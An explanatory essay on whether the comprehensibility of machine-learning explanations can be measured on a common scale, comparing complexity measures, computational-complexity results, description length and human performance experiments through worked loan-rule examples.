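The best reply is that Molnar and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to predict how compact and reliable the explanations of a finished model would be. People look at plots of a random forest's main effects instead of reading the forest directly, so how the model works inside doesn't matter for that purpose.

Each measure describes a property of those plots. NF is the number of plots, and MEC describes how complicated their curves are. IAS measures the plots' fidelity. The sum of the main effects acts as a surrogate for the model, and IAS is the share of variation in the model's predictions that this surrogate fails to reproduce. The measures can compare all model classes because they first convert every model into the same form of explanation.

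Rule B shows why a high IAS is a useful warning. An applicant who meets condition 2 but not condition 3 needs to meet condition 1 to get the loan, while one who meets condition 3 but not condition 2 loses the loan by meeting condition 1. These opposite effects cancel in the average, so the plot for condition 1 would be a flat line, which wrongly suggests that the condition doesn't matter. Molnar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained three models on 500 simulated cases. The higher a model's IAS, the further the curves for individual cases strayed from the average curve.

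The paper's change of title supports this reading. In April 2019 it was called *Quantifying Interpretability of Arbitrary Machine Learning Models Through Functional Decomposition*. By September the title referred only to quantifying "model complexity", with better post-hoc interpretability as the aim.

The reply works for models that people will see only through such plots, but not for models that people can read directly. A customer who sees Rule B written out as a tree has no use for a flat plot of condition 1, so an IAS of 0.5 is a reason to show the customer the tree rather than the plots.

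### Use in automated model selection

Later researchers mostly went back to using the measures to stand for interpretability. Software for automated machine learning tries many models and settings, so it needs a number it can compute for each candidate. Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC*, built all three measures into such a system as "a proxy for interpretability", but in their worked example, which predicts people's incomes, they optimised only error and fairness. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) also used the three measures as background for its own score.

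scikit-explain's *Feature Interactions* tools include functions for IAS and MEC. *Automatic Componentwise Boosting* (2021) describes a system based on a related idea. The system reports how much of a model's fit comes from single features, from pairs and from a more complex final stage. Even so, applications remained scarce. The survey *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) presented IAS and MEC as metrics used in practice, but its example was the original wine search.

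The most thorough later use changed the measures. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) kept the number of features but expressed it as a share of those available. It replaced IAS with the share of feature pairs that interact, and MEC with the share of features whose effect is not monotone (neither always upwards nor always downwards). It counts features 2 and 3 as interacting if feature 1 interacts with both.

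On 20 yes/no prediction tasks, their search found better sets of trade-offs than four standard methods combined. One task was to predict days with high ozone from 72 features. Boosted trees tuned only for accuracy used all 72 features and interactions between every pair, and scored 0.915 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model from the new search scored 0.878 with five features and no interactions. A user might well accept the lower score in return for a model with so few features.

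The 2019 and 2023 interaction measures rank the loan rules differently. Suppose the bank records five conditions. On the 2023 measure, which counts interacting pairs, Rule A scores 1 because all ten pairs interact, and Rule B scores 0.3 because three pairs count as interacting. But the 2019 measure, which measures the strength of interactions, gives Rule B the higher score when conditions are equally likely to hold or fail. Bischl helped to write both papers, so even researchers who share this approach have not settled what "less interaction" means.

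Schneider and colleagues also departed from measuring behaviour alone. Where possible, they inspected the model itself to find its features and interactions. They counted a feature as non-monotone unless the training settings forced its effect to go one way. Two models with identical predictions could therefore get different scores. They warn that a model with low scores can still be complex and need not be interpretable.

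Some comparisons between model classes still count parts. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six models on 40 tasks by the number of fitted units that a reviewer would have to inspect. A unit is a leaf in boosted trees, a table cell in an Explainable Boosting Machine, and a rule or linear term in a rule-based model. The comparison treats a leaf, a cell and a rule as equal.

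### Evidence from people

Molnar and colleagues did not test IAS or MEC on people, nor did Schneider and colleagues, and nobody else appears to have done so. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) did test the number of features, by varying how many features laypeople saw.

The closest test of MEC comes from Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*. They studied models that draw one curve per feature and add up the results, so their plots resemble the ones MEC describes. They showed 57 people a total of 144 curves without labels or context and asked how much mental effort each took, on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

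$$\text{predicted effort} = 1.724 + 1.377 \times \ln(1 + \text{number of kinks})$$

This formula explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. Kruschel and colleagues also mention a preliminary finding that more people misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort. The result supports the idea that a program can estimate from a curve's shape how hard it is to read. However, the evidence covers only single curves, and the ratings are people's own reports of effort. All the participants had also passed a test of reading line graphs that 26 others had failed.

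Kinks and MEC can rank the same curves in opposite orders. A staircase that climbs in four steps has no kinks, so its predicted effort is 1.7, but its MEC is 3. A nearly straight line with 50 tiny wiggles has a predicted effort of 7.1, but its MEC is 1, because a straight line explains more than 95% of its variation. Ignoring the wiggles makes sense when summarising the curve in one number but, if the ratings are a guide, is a mistake when judging how hard the plot is to read.

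## The view that computation or description length gives a common scale

Some researchers have tried to compare explanations of every form using computer science's general scales for how hard a problem is and how much information a text contains. One proposal rates a model class by how much computation it takes to answer questions about its models. Another rates an explanation by its length in bits.

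### Three questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, set out to test common beliefs such as "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks". They treat an explanation as the answer to a question about a model and a case, and they study three questions for models with yes/no features and a yes/no output:

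- Smallest change: can we flip the output by changing at most *k* features?
- Smallest sufficient reason: are there *k* or fewer features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are?
- Counting completions: if we know only some of the features, how many of the possible cases get a "yes"?

Rule A approves a loan if at least three of five conditions hold. An applicant who meets only conditions 1, 2 and 3 would be refused if any one of them failed, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is one condition. The smallest sufficient reason for the approval consists of all three. If only condition 1 is known to hold, 11 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four conditions lead to approval.

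Barceló and colleagues call one model class "strictly more c-interpretable" than another for a given question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for its models. Complexity classes group problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. Four matter here:

- Polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists count such problems as easy.
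- NP-complete: a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one that avoids explosive growth in the worst case.
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete: even checking a proposed answer is a hard problem.
- #P-complete: the program must count all the solutions, which most researchers believe is harder still.

The comparison covers decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, which cuts Rule A from 19 tests to nine. A perceptron is a linear model with a threshold, such as a points table. The neural networks are perceptrons stacked in layers.

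| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier than the other two classes, which fits the common belief. Using a finer scale and further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

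Whether a tree or a linear model takes less computation to explain depends on the question. To find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model, a program ranks the features by how much they contribute to the output and adds them in that order until they guarantee the output. In a tree, the conditions on the path to a leaf always form a sufficient reason, but it may not be the smallest. For example, if a tree tests whether at least two of three features are present, a path can check all three even though two of them are enough to settle the output. In a large tree, the search for the smallest reason can involve an enormous number of feature combinations.

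Counting approvals is easier for a tree than for a linear model. In a tree, a program can add them up from the leaves to the top in one pass. For a linear model, it has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. A bank that followed this proposal would therefore have to know which question its customers will ask before it could choose between a tree and a points table. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the question asked, and say that a more robust definition would have to do without specific questions.

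The linear model's disadvantage in counting also depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tally how many combinations give each total and solve the problem in polynomial time. The points tables that doctors use, with whole points between −10 and 10, are therefore no harder than trees on any of the three questions, and easier on one.

### Ensembles, rule sets and rule lists

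Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the analysis to ensembles, in which several models vote. Besides the three questions above, they considered whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason, which Barceló and colleagues had also studied, and how much of the output the Shapley value, a standard formula, credits to each feature. Four of the five questions can be answered in polynomial time for a single tree, but all five are hard for voting trees, even if every tree is small.

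Limiting the number of trees helps more. With *k* trees of at most *m* leaves each, a program can go through every combination of leaves, of which there are at most *m*ᵏ, and this is enough to answer four of the five questions. Three trees with 20 leaves each give 8,000 combinations, while ten such trees give about 10 trillion. With linear models, finding the smallest change is NP-complete even when there are only two voters.

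Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when interpretability is a priority. This can be bad advice for a human reader. Rule A is a majority vote of five trees with one test each, and the equivalent single tree has 20 leaves. Bassan and colleagues do distinguish "computational interpretability" from human understanding, and their advice concerns only the former.

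Rule sets and rule lists do worse than trees on this scale, although people tend to regard all three as readable. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, showed that finding the smallest change is polynomial for a tree but NP-hard for a rule set or rule list, even when every rule is short. One cause is that it can be difficult to tell whether a rule set ever changes its answer. Consider these rules:

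- Approve if condition 1 holds.
- Approve if condition 2 fails.
- Approve if condition 2 holds and condition 1 fails.
- Otherwise refuse.

The rules approve everybody. In a tree this would be obvious, because every leaf would read "approve", but in a rule set we have to check that the rules together cover every case. That is easy with four lines, but with hundreds of overlapping rules it may be infeasible even for a computer. Ordyniak and colleagues also found that the problem becomes manageable when the number of rules is small.

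Even the advantage of trees over neural networks depends on which inputs an explanation must cover. A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur in practice. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies what happens when a second model screens out unrealistic inputs. Explaining the tree's output then becomes at least as hard as explaining the output of the screening model, which may well be a neural network.

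### Easy for a computer, hard for a person

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability correlates with folk wisdom about a subjective one, and they do not claim to have found the right notion. The correlation holds at the extremes, since most questions are computationally easier to answer for trees and linear models than for neural networks, but there are good reasons not to expect much more from it.

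Polynomial time does not limit the size of the model. A program can count the approvals in a tree with 1,000 leaves almost instantly, but a person would have to do hundreds of small sums without a mistake. All trees get the same rating whatever their size, as they do with Bibal and Frénay's grades.

The hard cases also become easy to compute when a model is small enough to read. A computer can answer all three questions about Rule A by trying all 32 kinds of applicant, whichever form the rule takes. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they can't be used to compare one five-line table with one four-leaf tree.

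Besides, the person reading an explanation rarely computes it. The bank's software finds the smallest change and prints "one more year in your job would have been enough". Whether the customer understands that sentence does not depend on how long the software took to find it. The bank can use the theorems to find out whether its software can always produce such sentences in a reasonable time.

### The shortest description

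The proposal to measure length starts from the fact that we can write any explanation, whether a tree, a table or a paragraph, as a string of bits. A simple explanation is then one with a short description. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the underlying theory in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x* in a programming language *L* is the length of the shortest program *p* that prints it:

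$$K_L(x) = \min\{\,|p| : L(p) = x\,\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list can print them.

The obvious worry is that the result depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages *L* and *M*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every text *x*,

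$$|K_L(x) - K_M(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for *M*, written in *L*. Putting this interpreter in front of a program from *M* allows the program to run in *L*. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program prints. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where *c* doesn't need to be larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

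For long texts, the constant difference in description length between languages hardly matters. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's estimate that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically unique, though he doubted that anyone could choose one language without being arbitrary.

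But an explanation that a person can understand is much shorter than *War and Peace*. Any rule about five yes/no conditions can be fully described in 32 bits, one for each kind of applicant, so an uncertainty of hundreds of bits is many times the length of the rule. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, call this a "fundamental problem" for short sequences, and *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) concludes that there are infinitely many complexities, depending on the machine.

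### Two codes for two rules

Suppose the bank records five conditions and wants to know whether Rule A is simpler than Rule B, which uses condition 2 if condition 1 holds and condition 3 otherwise. We can design two codes that both begin with one bit indicating whether a full list of 32 decisions or a more compact description follows.

In the threshold code, the compact description uses five bits to mark which conditions count and three bits to give the number required. Rule A takes 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 bits. Rule B has no threshold form, so it needs the full list and takes 33 bits.

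In the tree code, every leaf takes two bits (one to mark it as a leaf and one for the decision) and every test takes four (one to mark it as a test and three to name the condition). Rule B has three tests and four leaves, so it takes 1 + 12 + 8 = 21 bits. Rule A would need 117 bits as a tree, so the full list is shorter.

| Code | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold code | 9 bits | 33 bits |
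| Tree code | 33 bits | 21 bits |

Which rule is simpler depends on the code. The invariance theorem holds, since no description in either code takes more than 33 bits and the lengths can't differ by more than 32. But that 32-bit constant is as large as the full list of decisions.

Putting both kinds of description into one code doesn't settle which rule is simpler. With a second bit to mark the type, Rule A would take 10 bits and Rule B 22, but another designer could make the single bit "1" stand for Rule B. As Romano and colleagues point out, any sequence has minimal complexity in some language.

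Another difficulty is that the length of the *shortest* program that reproduces a rule's decisions, like the measures of Molnar and colleagues, can't distinguish two forms of the same rule. To distinguish them, we have to measure each description as written, which makes the choice of code even more important.

### Simplicity and vocabulary

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point in the 1950s with two invented words, "grue" and "bleen". Something is "grue" if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. We find "all emeralds are green" simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because we need a date to explain "grue", but somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to explain "green". Goodman chose between such words by looking at which ones people had used in successful predictions, so he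 relied on human practice rather than the form of the sentence.

Similarly, if the bank's staff have a name for the check in Rule B, such as "the standard income test", they can state the rule in a few words, while a new customer needs the whole definition. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore defines the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. This is sensible, but it gives the same explanation different lengths for readers with different backgrounds.

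Romano and colleagues tried to build a code like the one people use for sequences, just as psychologists have looked for a measure of complexity that predicts how people learn yes/no concepts. An ordinary programming language is too powerful, because a short program can produce the first 40 binary digits of π after the point, yet people see no pattern in them. Romano and colleagues designed a weaker language, based on operations such as printing and repeating, and used it to analyse sequences that people had produced while trying to be random. These sequences had lower complexity than those from a computer's random-number generator. The language also predicted the rest of a person's sequence better when it was fitted to the earlier part of that sequence than when an average fit was used. If people's codes differ even in this simple task, a length in bits has to be stated relative to a particular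 person's code.

### Description length for neural networks

Despite these problems, description length has become popular among researchers who study the insides of neural networks. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a network's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They treat the explanation as a message to a friend. It has two parts: the active entries with their strengths, and the dictionary that the friend needs to decode them. If the dictionary has *D* entries, *a* of them are active and each strength takes *B* bits, the first part needs at most about

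$$a \times (B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}$$

For GPT-2, an early language model, a typical autoencoder uses 65 active entries out of 25,000. At seven bits per strength, this takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the network's 768 internal numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that one entry is always enough. By the formula, this takes about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) With either figure, the typical autoencoder gives the shortest message, although it loses some information.

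Measuring bits improves on counting active entries, which would have favoured the absurd dictionary. It also helps in less extreme cases. Suppose two entries are each active half the time, independently of each other. Adding a third entry for "both at once" reduces the average number of active entries from 1 to 0.75, but lengthens the message from 2 bits to about 2.4. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used pen strokes, while other settings produced small fragments or nearly complete digits. The strokes do seem the most natural parts, though the researchers judged this themselves rather than testing it with readers.

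The figure of 1,405 bits leaves out the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore it because its size is fixed and becomes negligible over a large data set. But someone who wants an explanation of a single prediction may spend more effort learning the dictionary than reading the explanation, just as an interpreter may be longer than the program it runs.

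Ayonrinde and colleagues also argue that a short message isn't enough. They require "independent additivity", meaning that a reader can understand each entry separately and then combine the meanings. If we treat Rule B's three conditions as entries, the rule fails this kind of requirement, because nobody can tell what condition 1 contributes without knowing the other two. The requirement does a lot to make messages readable, and it is separate from their length.

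In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes a model's components and connections, and a program can compute its length. The second relates those components to human concepts, and its length depends on the reader. Rewriting the model more compactly improves the explanation only if it shortens the first part by at least as much as it lengthens the second. They prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. But choosing such a code requires already knowing which models are easier to interpret, which is what a measure of comprehensibility is supposed to determine.

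Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a method called compact proofs, which combines length with computation. It turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation gives a strong guarantee through a proof that takes little computation. The method can compare explanations that describe the same network in different ways, but it measures the computer's effort rather than a person's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider it an open question how to measure simplicity, because counting entities, counting bits and finding the shortest program can rank the same explanations differently.

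Description length is more useful for showing what is impossible. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that a completely faithful explanation of an AI system can't be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of the true relation between inputs and outputs, if the system reproduces that relation exactly. When this minimum is millions of bits, a few hundred bits for the choice of language don't matter, because the explanation is too long for anyone to read in any language.

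There is still no common scale for explanations that people might read. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, broke a language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, using as few of them as possible to account for each output. They call the length of the resulting description "merely a proxy measure" for the length of the computation, and say they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

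## The view that only people's performance measures comprehensibility

A bank choosing between a points table and a decision tree could test both on its customers. It would show the table to one group and the tree to another, describe the same applicants to both groups, and ask which applicants will get the loan. The bank could then compare each group's percentage of correct answers and average time, without deciding how many splits in the tree are equivalent to one weight in the table. It could also test a chart or a paragraph of prose using the same measures.

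Supporters of this view argue that to show that the number of leaves or bits is a good proxy for comprehensibility, a researcher has to compare it with something, most obviously how well people do with the explanation. If the two disagree, they say, the proxy is wrong. Muggleton and colleagues found such a disagreement when they tested students on four definitions of family relations. The students did worst on "ancestor", whose definition is short but refers back to itself.

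The idea for the test came from schools, where a child reads a short text and answers questions about it, some of which require inference. The share of correct answers is the child's comprehension score. In this test, the students read logical rules instead of a story.

### Definitions based on performance

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person can take a case and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Later researchers use the word more loosely, for how well a person can work out a model's output from the model or its explanation. Lipton points out that a large model may need little work for a single prediction. Rule A (approve if at least three of five conditions hold) has 20 leaves as a tree, but reaching any one of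 them takes at most five tests. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but people's capacity is so limited that a large enough linear model, rule list or tree will exceed it. He concludes that none of these classes is inherently interpretable and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim define comprehensibility in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* by counting the mistakes people make when they apply a model. They note that this definition matches the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's account of language, in which understanding a text means being able to draw valid conclusions from it. They distinguish comprehensibility from whether a model agrees with what the reader already knows and whether the reader finds it convincing. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered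 days and falling ones on even-numbered days is absurd, but anyone can apply it. The distinction is useful to a bank, because a customer who thinks a rule is unfair may still understand it perfectly.

Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a set of rules, for a given population, as the average accuracy with which its members classify new cases after studying the rules briefly and then losing sight of them. (In their experiment on family relations, the rules appeared again when the questions began, so the scores depended less on memory than the definition implies.)

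Both definitions draw the new cases at random, so people can score well without using the explanation. Suppose each condition holds for 90% of applicants, independently of the others. A customer who ignores the explanation and always answers "approve" will be right about 99% of the time for Rule A, but 90% of the time for Rule B, which looks at condition 2 if condition 1 holds and at condition 3 otherwise. Rule A would seem more comprehensible even if nobody had read either rule. The experimenter can prevent this by using equal numbers of approvals and refusals, or by subtracting the score of people who saw no explanation.

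Michie's ultra-strong criterion has such a baseline built in, because people taught by the machine must outperform people who have studied only the data. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, this makes the quality of an explanation a matter for experiment. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison into a formula:

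$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy after studying examples alone}$$

They call an explanation beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. Counting the parts of an explanation cannot show that it is worse than no explanation.

### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

Muggleton and colleagues were the first to demonstrate Michie's criterion, in a study of 43 cognitive science students. They disguised the "grandparent" relation as a fact about invented chemicals so that nobody could rely on knowledge of families. In one group, 22 students tried to find the pattern from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. They then saw four rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. A second group, which saw the rules without searching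 for the pattern first, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower.

The rules clearly helped, but by how much is less certain. Five of the seven questions asked whether a statement was true, so tossing a coin for those five would have earned 2.5 points on average. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions unanswered or chose "don't know". Part of the improvement may therefore come from students who now felt able to answer.

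Ai and colleagues found both harm and benefit from explanations. Their Island Game has the same structure as Noughts and Crosses. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned a winning strategy, which the researchers translated into text and pictures. They compared 29 online workers who saw these explanations with 29 who practised on similar positions without them.

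In positions that a player could win in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). In positions that took three moves, its performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005), and in one-move positions the explanations made no difference. Ai and colleagues think the three-move strategy was too complex to learn in full, so people applied fragments of it. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the analysis covered only people with middling initial scores. A repeat with nine students showed no significant effect.

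*LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy* (2025) applies the same kind of test to explanations written by language models, judging them by comparing people's predictive performance. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which step-by-step explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a method of putting items in order.

### Levels of testing and common tasks

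Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluation into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do their real work, as when doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special expertise, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part, and a formula serves as a proxy.

Only the first two kinds of evaluation measure people's performance. Tests in which experts do real work give the strongest evidence, but experts are expensive and have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation's benefit with that of one written by a person. Simpler tasks allow more participants and make factors such as time pressure easier to control.

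Rule B can illustrate the three usual tasks. In a prediction task, the experimenter describes an applicant who meets conditions 1 and 3 and asks what the bank decides. The correct answer is that it refuses the loan. In a verification task, the experimenter says that the bank approved someone who meets only condition 3 and asks whether that follows from the rule, which it does. In the third task, people look for a change that would alter the output. The refused applicant could get the loan by meeting condition 2 or, less obviously, by no longer meeting condition 1.

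No version of these tests has become standard. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reviews the recent surveys of the field and concludes that there is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

### Comparisons between forms

Researchers have used performance tests to compare forms of model that can't be compared by counting their parts. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with one of four forms: decision tables, trees that split in two at each test, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables than with the other forms.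 In a vote afterwards, they also preferred the tables for ease of use.

People's performance also depends on whether rules must be read in order. Muggleton and colleagues summarise an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) that compared ordered rule lists with sets whose rules a person can read separately. People answered questions about the sets faster and more accurately. When they described in writing which cases belonged to a class, they were three times as accurate with the sets and wrote less.

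Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether readable models are easier to understand than black boxes, which are too complex to read. They used two public policy questions: which Portuguese students were at risk of failing, and which houses in King County, Washington, a tax inspector should visit first. Some participants worked with a linear model or a decision tree, and others with a black box, either alone or with SHAP, a method that credits each feature with a share of the output. Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or house, and to name the feature that mattered most to an output.

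Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between readable models and black boxes, with 160 observations for each kind of model in each policy area. People working with black boxes performed best on both tasks in both areas. These results count against the assumption that a readable model must be easier to understand, though they don't prove that the two kinds are equally easy. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information, such as a tree diagram, can confuse people, but they stress that they are not endorsing black boxes in general.

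When people were asked for the most important feature, the tree diagram often led them to pick the one at the top, whether or not it was the right answer. This question is harder to score than a prediction because the correct answer depends on how the experimenter defines importance. In Rule B, for example, condition 1 is at the top of the tree, but if each condition holds for half of all applicants, it has no main effect, while conditions 2 and 3 do. Yet reversing any one of the three conditions changes the decision for half of all applicants, so by that standard they are equally important.

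### A score for one reader, task and display

Critics object that a test score depends not only on the explanation but also on who reads it, what they have to do and how it looks. The experiments above support this. In a pilot for the test on family relations, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic answered every question correctly, but the cognitive science students in the main experiment made many mistakes. Students who saw rules with the words "father" and "mother" understood them more easily than students who saw the same rules with meaningless labels. Before Ai and colleagues invented the Island Game, they ran three trials with ordinary Noughts and Crosses, on undergraduates, schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, while the children were overwhelmed. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential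 human teaching* (2022) also reports that people understand machine-learned concepts better if they encounter them in order of increasing complexity.

The usual reply is that comprehension does depend on the person. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility relative to a population, and doctors accept drug trials even though a drug's effect depends on the patient. A bank that wants to know what its own customers will understand should test them with the display it plans to use.

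This reply is good enough for the bank, but it weakens the claim to a common scale. Percentages from two experiments have the same unit, but they cannot be ranked together if the readers or tasks differed. Which of two forms ranks higher may also depend on the task. A customer can predict Rule A's decision from the 20-leaf tree by following one path. To find a change that would reverse a refusal, the customer has to search other branches, whereas a customer who meets two conditions can see from "at least three of five" that any one more will do. People using the tree would probably do much worse on the second task than on the first.

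Some explanations don't support the same tasks as others. A chart that ranks features by importance doesn't let anyone predict whether a particular applicant will get a loan. An experimenter can ask people different questions about such a chart, but then a difference in scores may come from the questions rather than the explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to study this dependence with a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column a method of explanation, and each cell people's performance with that method on that task. Researchers could then use statistical analysis to look for a few hidden factors that predict performance, such as how much time people have or how expert they are. Every cell would need its own experiment, so the table would be very expensive to fill. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warns that the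 factors would be biased unless the table covered methods, applications and measures evenly. Researchers tend to publish and imitate the methods that score best, so the coverage would probably be uneven.

### Correct answers without understanding

People can score well with a wrong idea of the rule. Suppose a customer reads Rule B and concludes that the bank approves anyone who meets condition 2. If each condition holds for half of all applicants, this customer will predict 75% of decisions correctly and has a 13% chance of answering seven random questions without a mistake. People can also score well by using common sense. Some participants in Bell and colleagues' experiment may have predicted a black box's outputs by guessing which students were likely to fail.

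The experiment on family relations provides evidence of this gap. Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students to name each relation and answer questions about it. For "grandfather", 46 students gave a wrong name, but they answered 5.15 of the seven questions correctly on average, compared with 6.68 for those who named it correctly. In the Island Game, nobody gave a good description of the three-move strategy, though 48% to 74% of the moves people were trying to describe were correct, depending on the group.

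Better questions can expose many of these mistakes. The customer who misread Rule B will be wrong about every applicant who fails condition 1 and meets exactly one of the other two conditions, so a careful experimenter will include such applicants. A person could follow Rule A's tree to the right answer every time without noticing that the tree only counts conditions up to three. Asking them whether it matters which three conditions an applicant meets would reveal whether they had noticed.

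Whether this reply succeeds depends on what understanding is. If Johnson-Laird is right that understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions, then someone who passes a varied enough test understands the explanation, and there is nothing more to measure. Someone who thinks understanding involves more than this will never accept a test as conclusive, but they would need to say what is missing, and a specific answer can usually be made into another test question.

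Herman notes that people find it easier to understand explanations that match their expectations, so an explanation may score well in an experiment because it is persuasive, even if it is unfaithful to the model. If the bank explained Rule A with the earlier surrogate, "at least two of the first three conditions", customers could apply it perfectly, although its fidelity is only 81%. Even if researchers scored the answers against the bank's real decisions, these customers would score 81%, while customers who had the exact tree but made a mistake on one applicant in four would score 75%. Herman suggests first building the most faithful explanation possible in a given form and then adapting it to the reader, so that researchers can evaluate the two steps separately. For the bank, that means reporting fidelity next to the customers' scores.

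### Reading too much into an explanation

A person may understand everything in an explanation and still draw a false conclusion from it. If the bank tells an applicant "you would have been approved if you had met condition 2", the applicant may conclude that everyone needs condition 2. Under Rule B, only people who meet condition 1 need it.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for such conclusions with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of a model that predicts the risk of disease. The model was a decision tree for about half the participants and logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes, for the rest. Each explanation came with two statements, which people had to mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the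 two statements.

| Explanation | Correct answers on the statement it settles |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Bar chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% |
| Sentence giving a change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as a diagram or formula | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanation left open. For example, many people who saw how two features affected one patient's prediction assumed those two were the most influential of all seven. People did best with the sentence about a change, but only 39% of them correctly answered that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers.

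Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also more misleading. People best understood what the two charts showed, and they drew more false conclusions from the charts than from the sentence. But the model itself was as hard to understand as the sentence, and in the main analysis the charts were not significantly more misleading than the model. People who understood more of what the explanations showed also did not do significantly better or worse on the open statements. Some of the errors may come from a habit of avoiding the answer "Impossible to infer", which was always right for an open statement and never for a settled one. Anyone with this habit would seem to be reading too much into every explanation.

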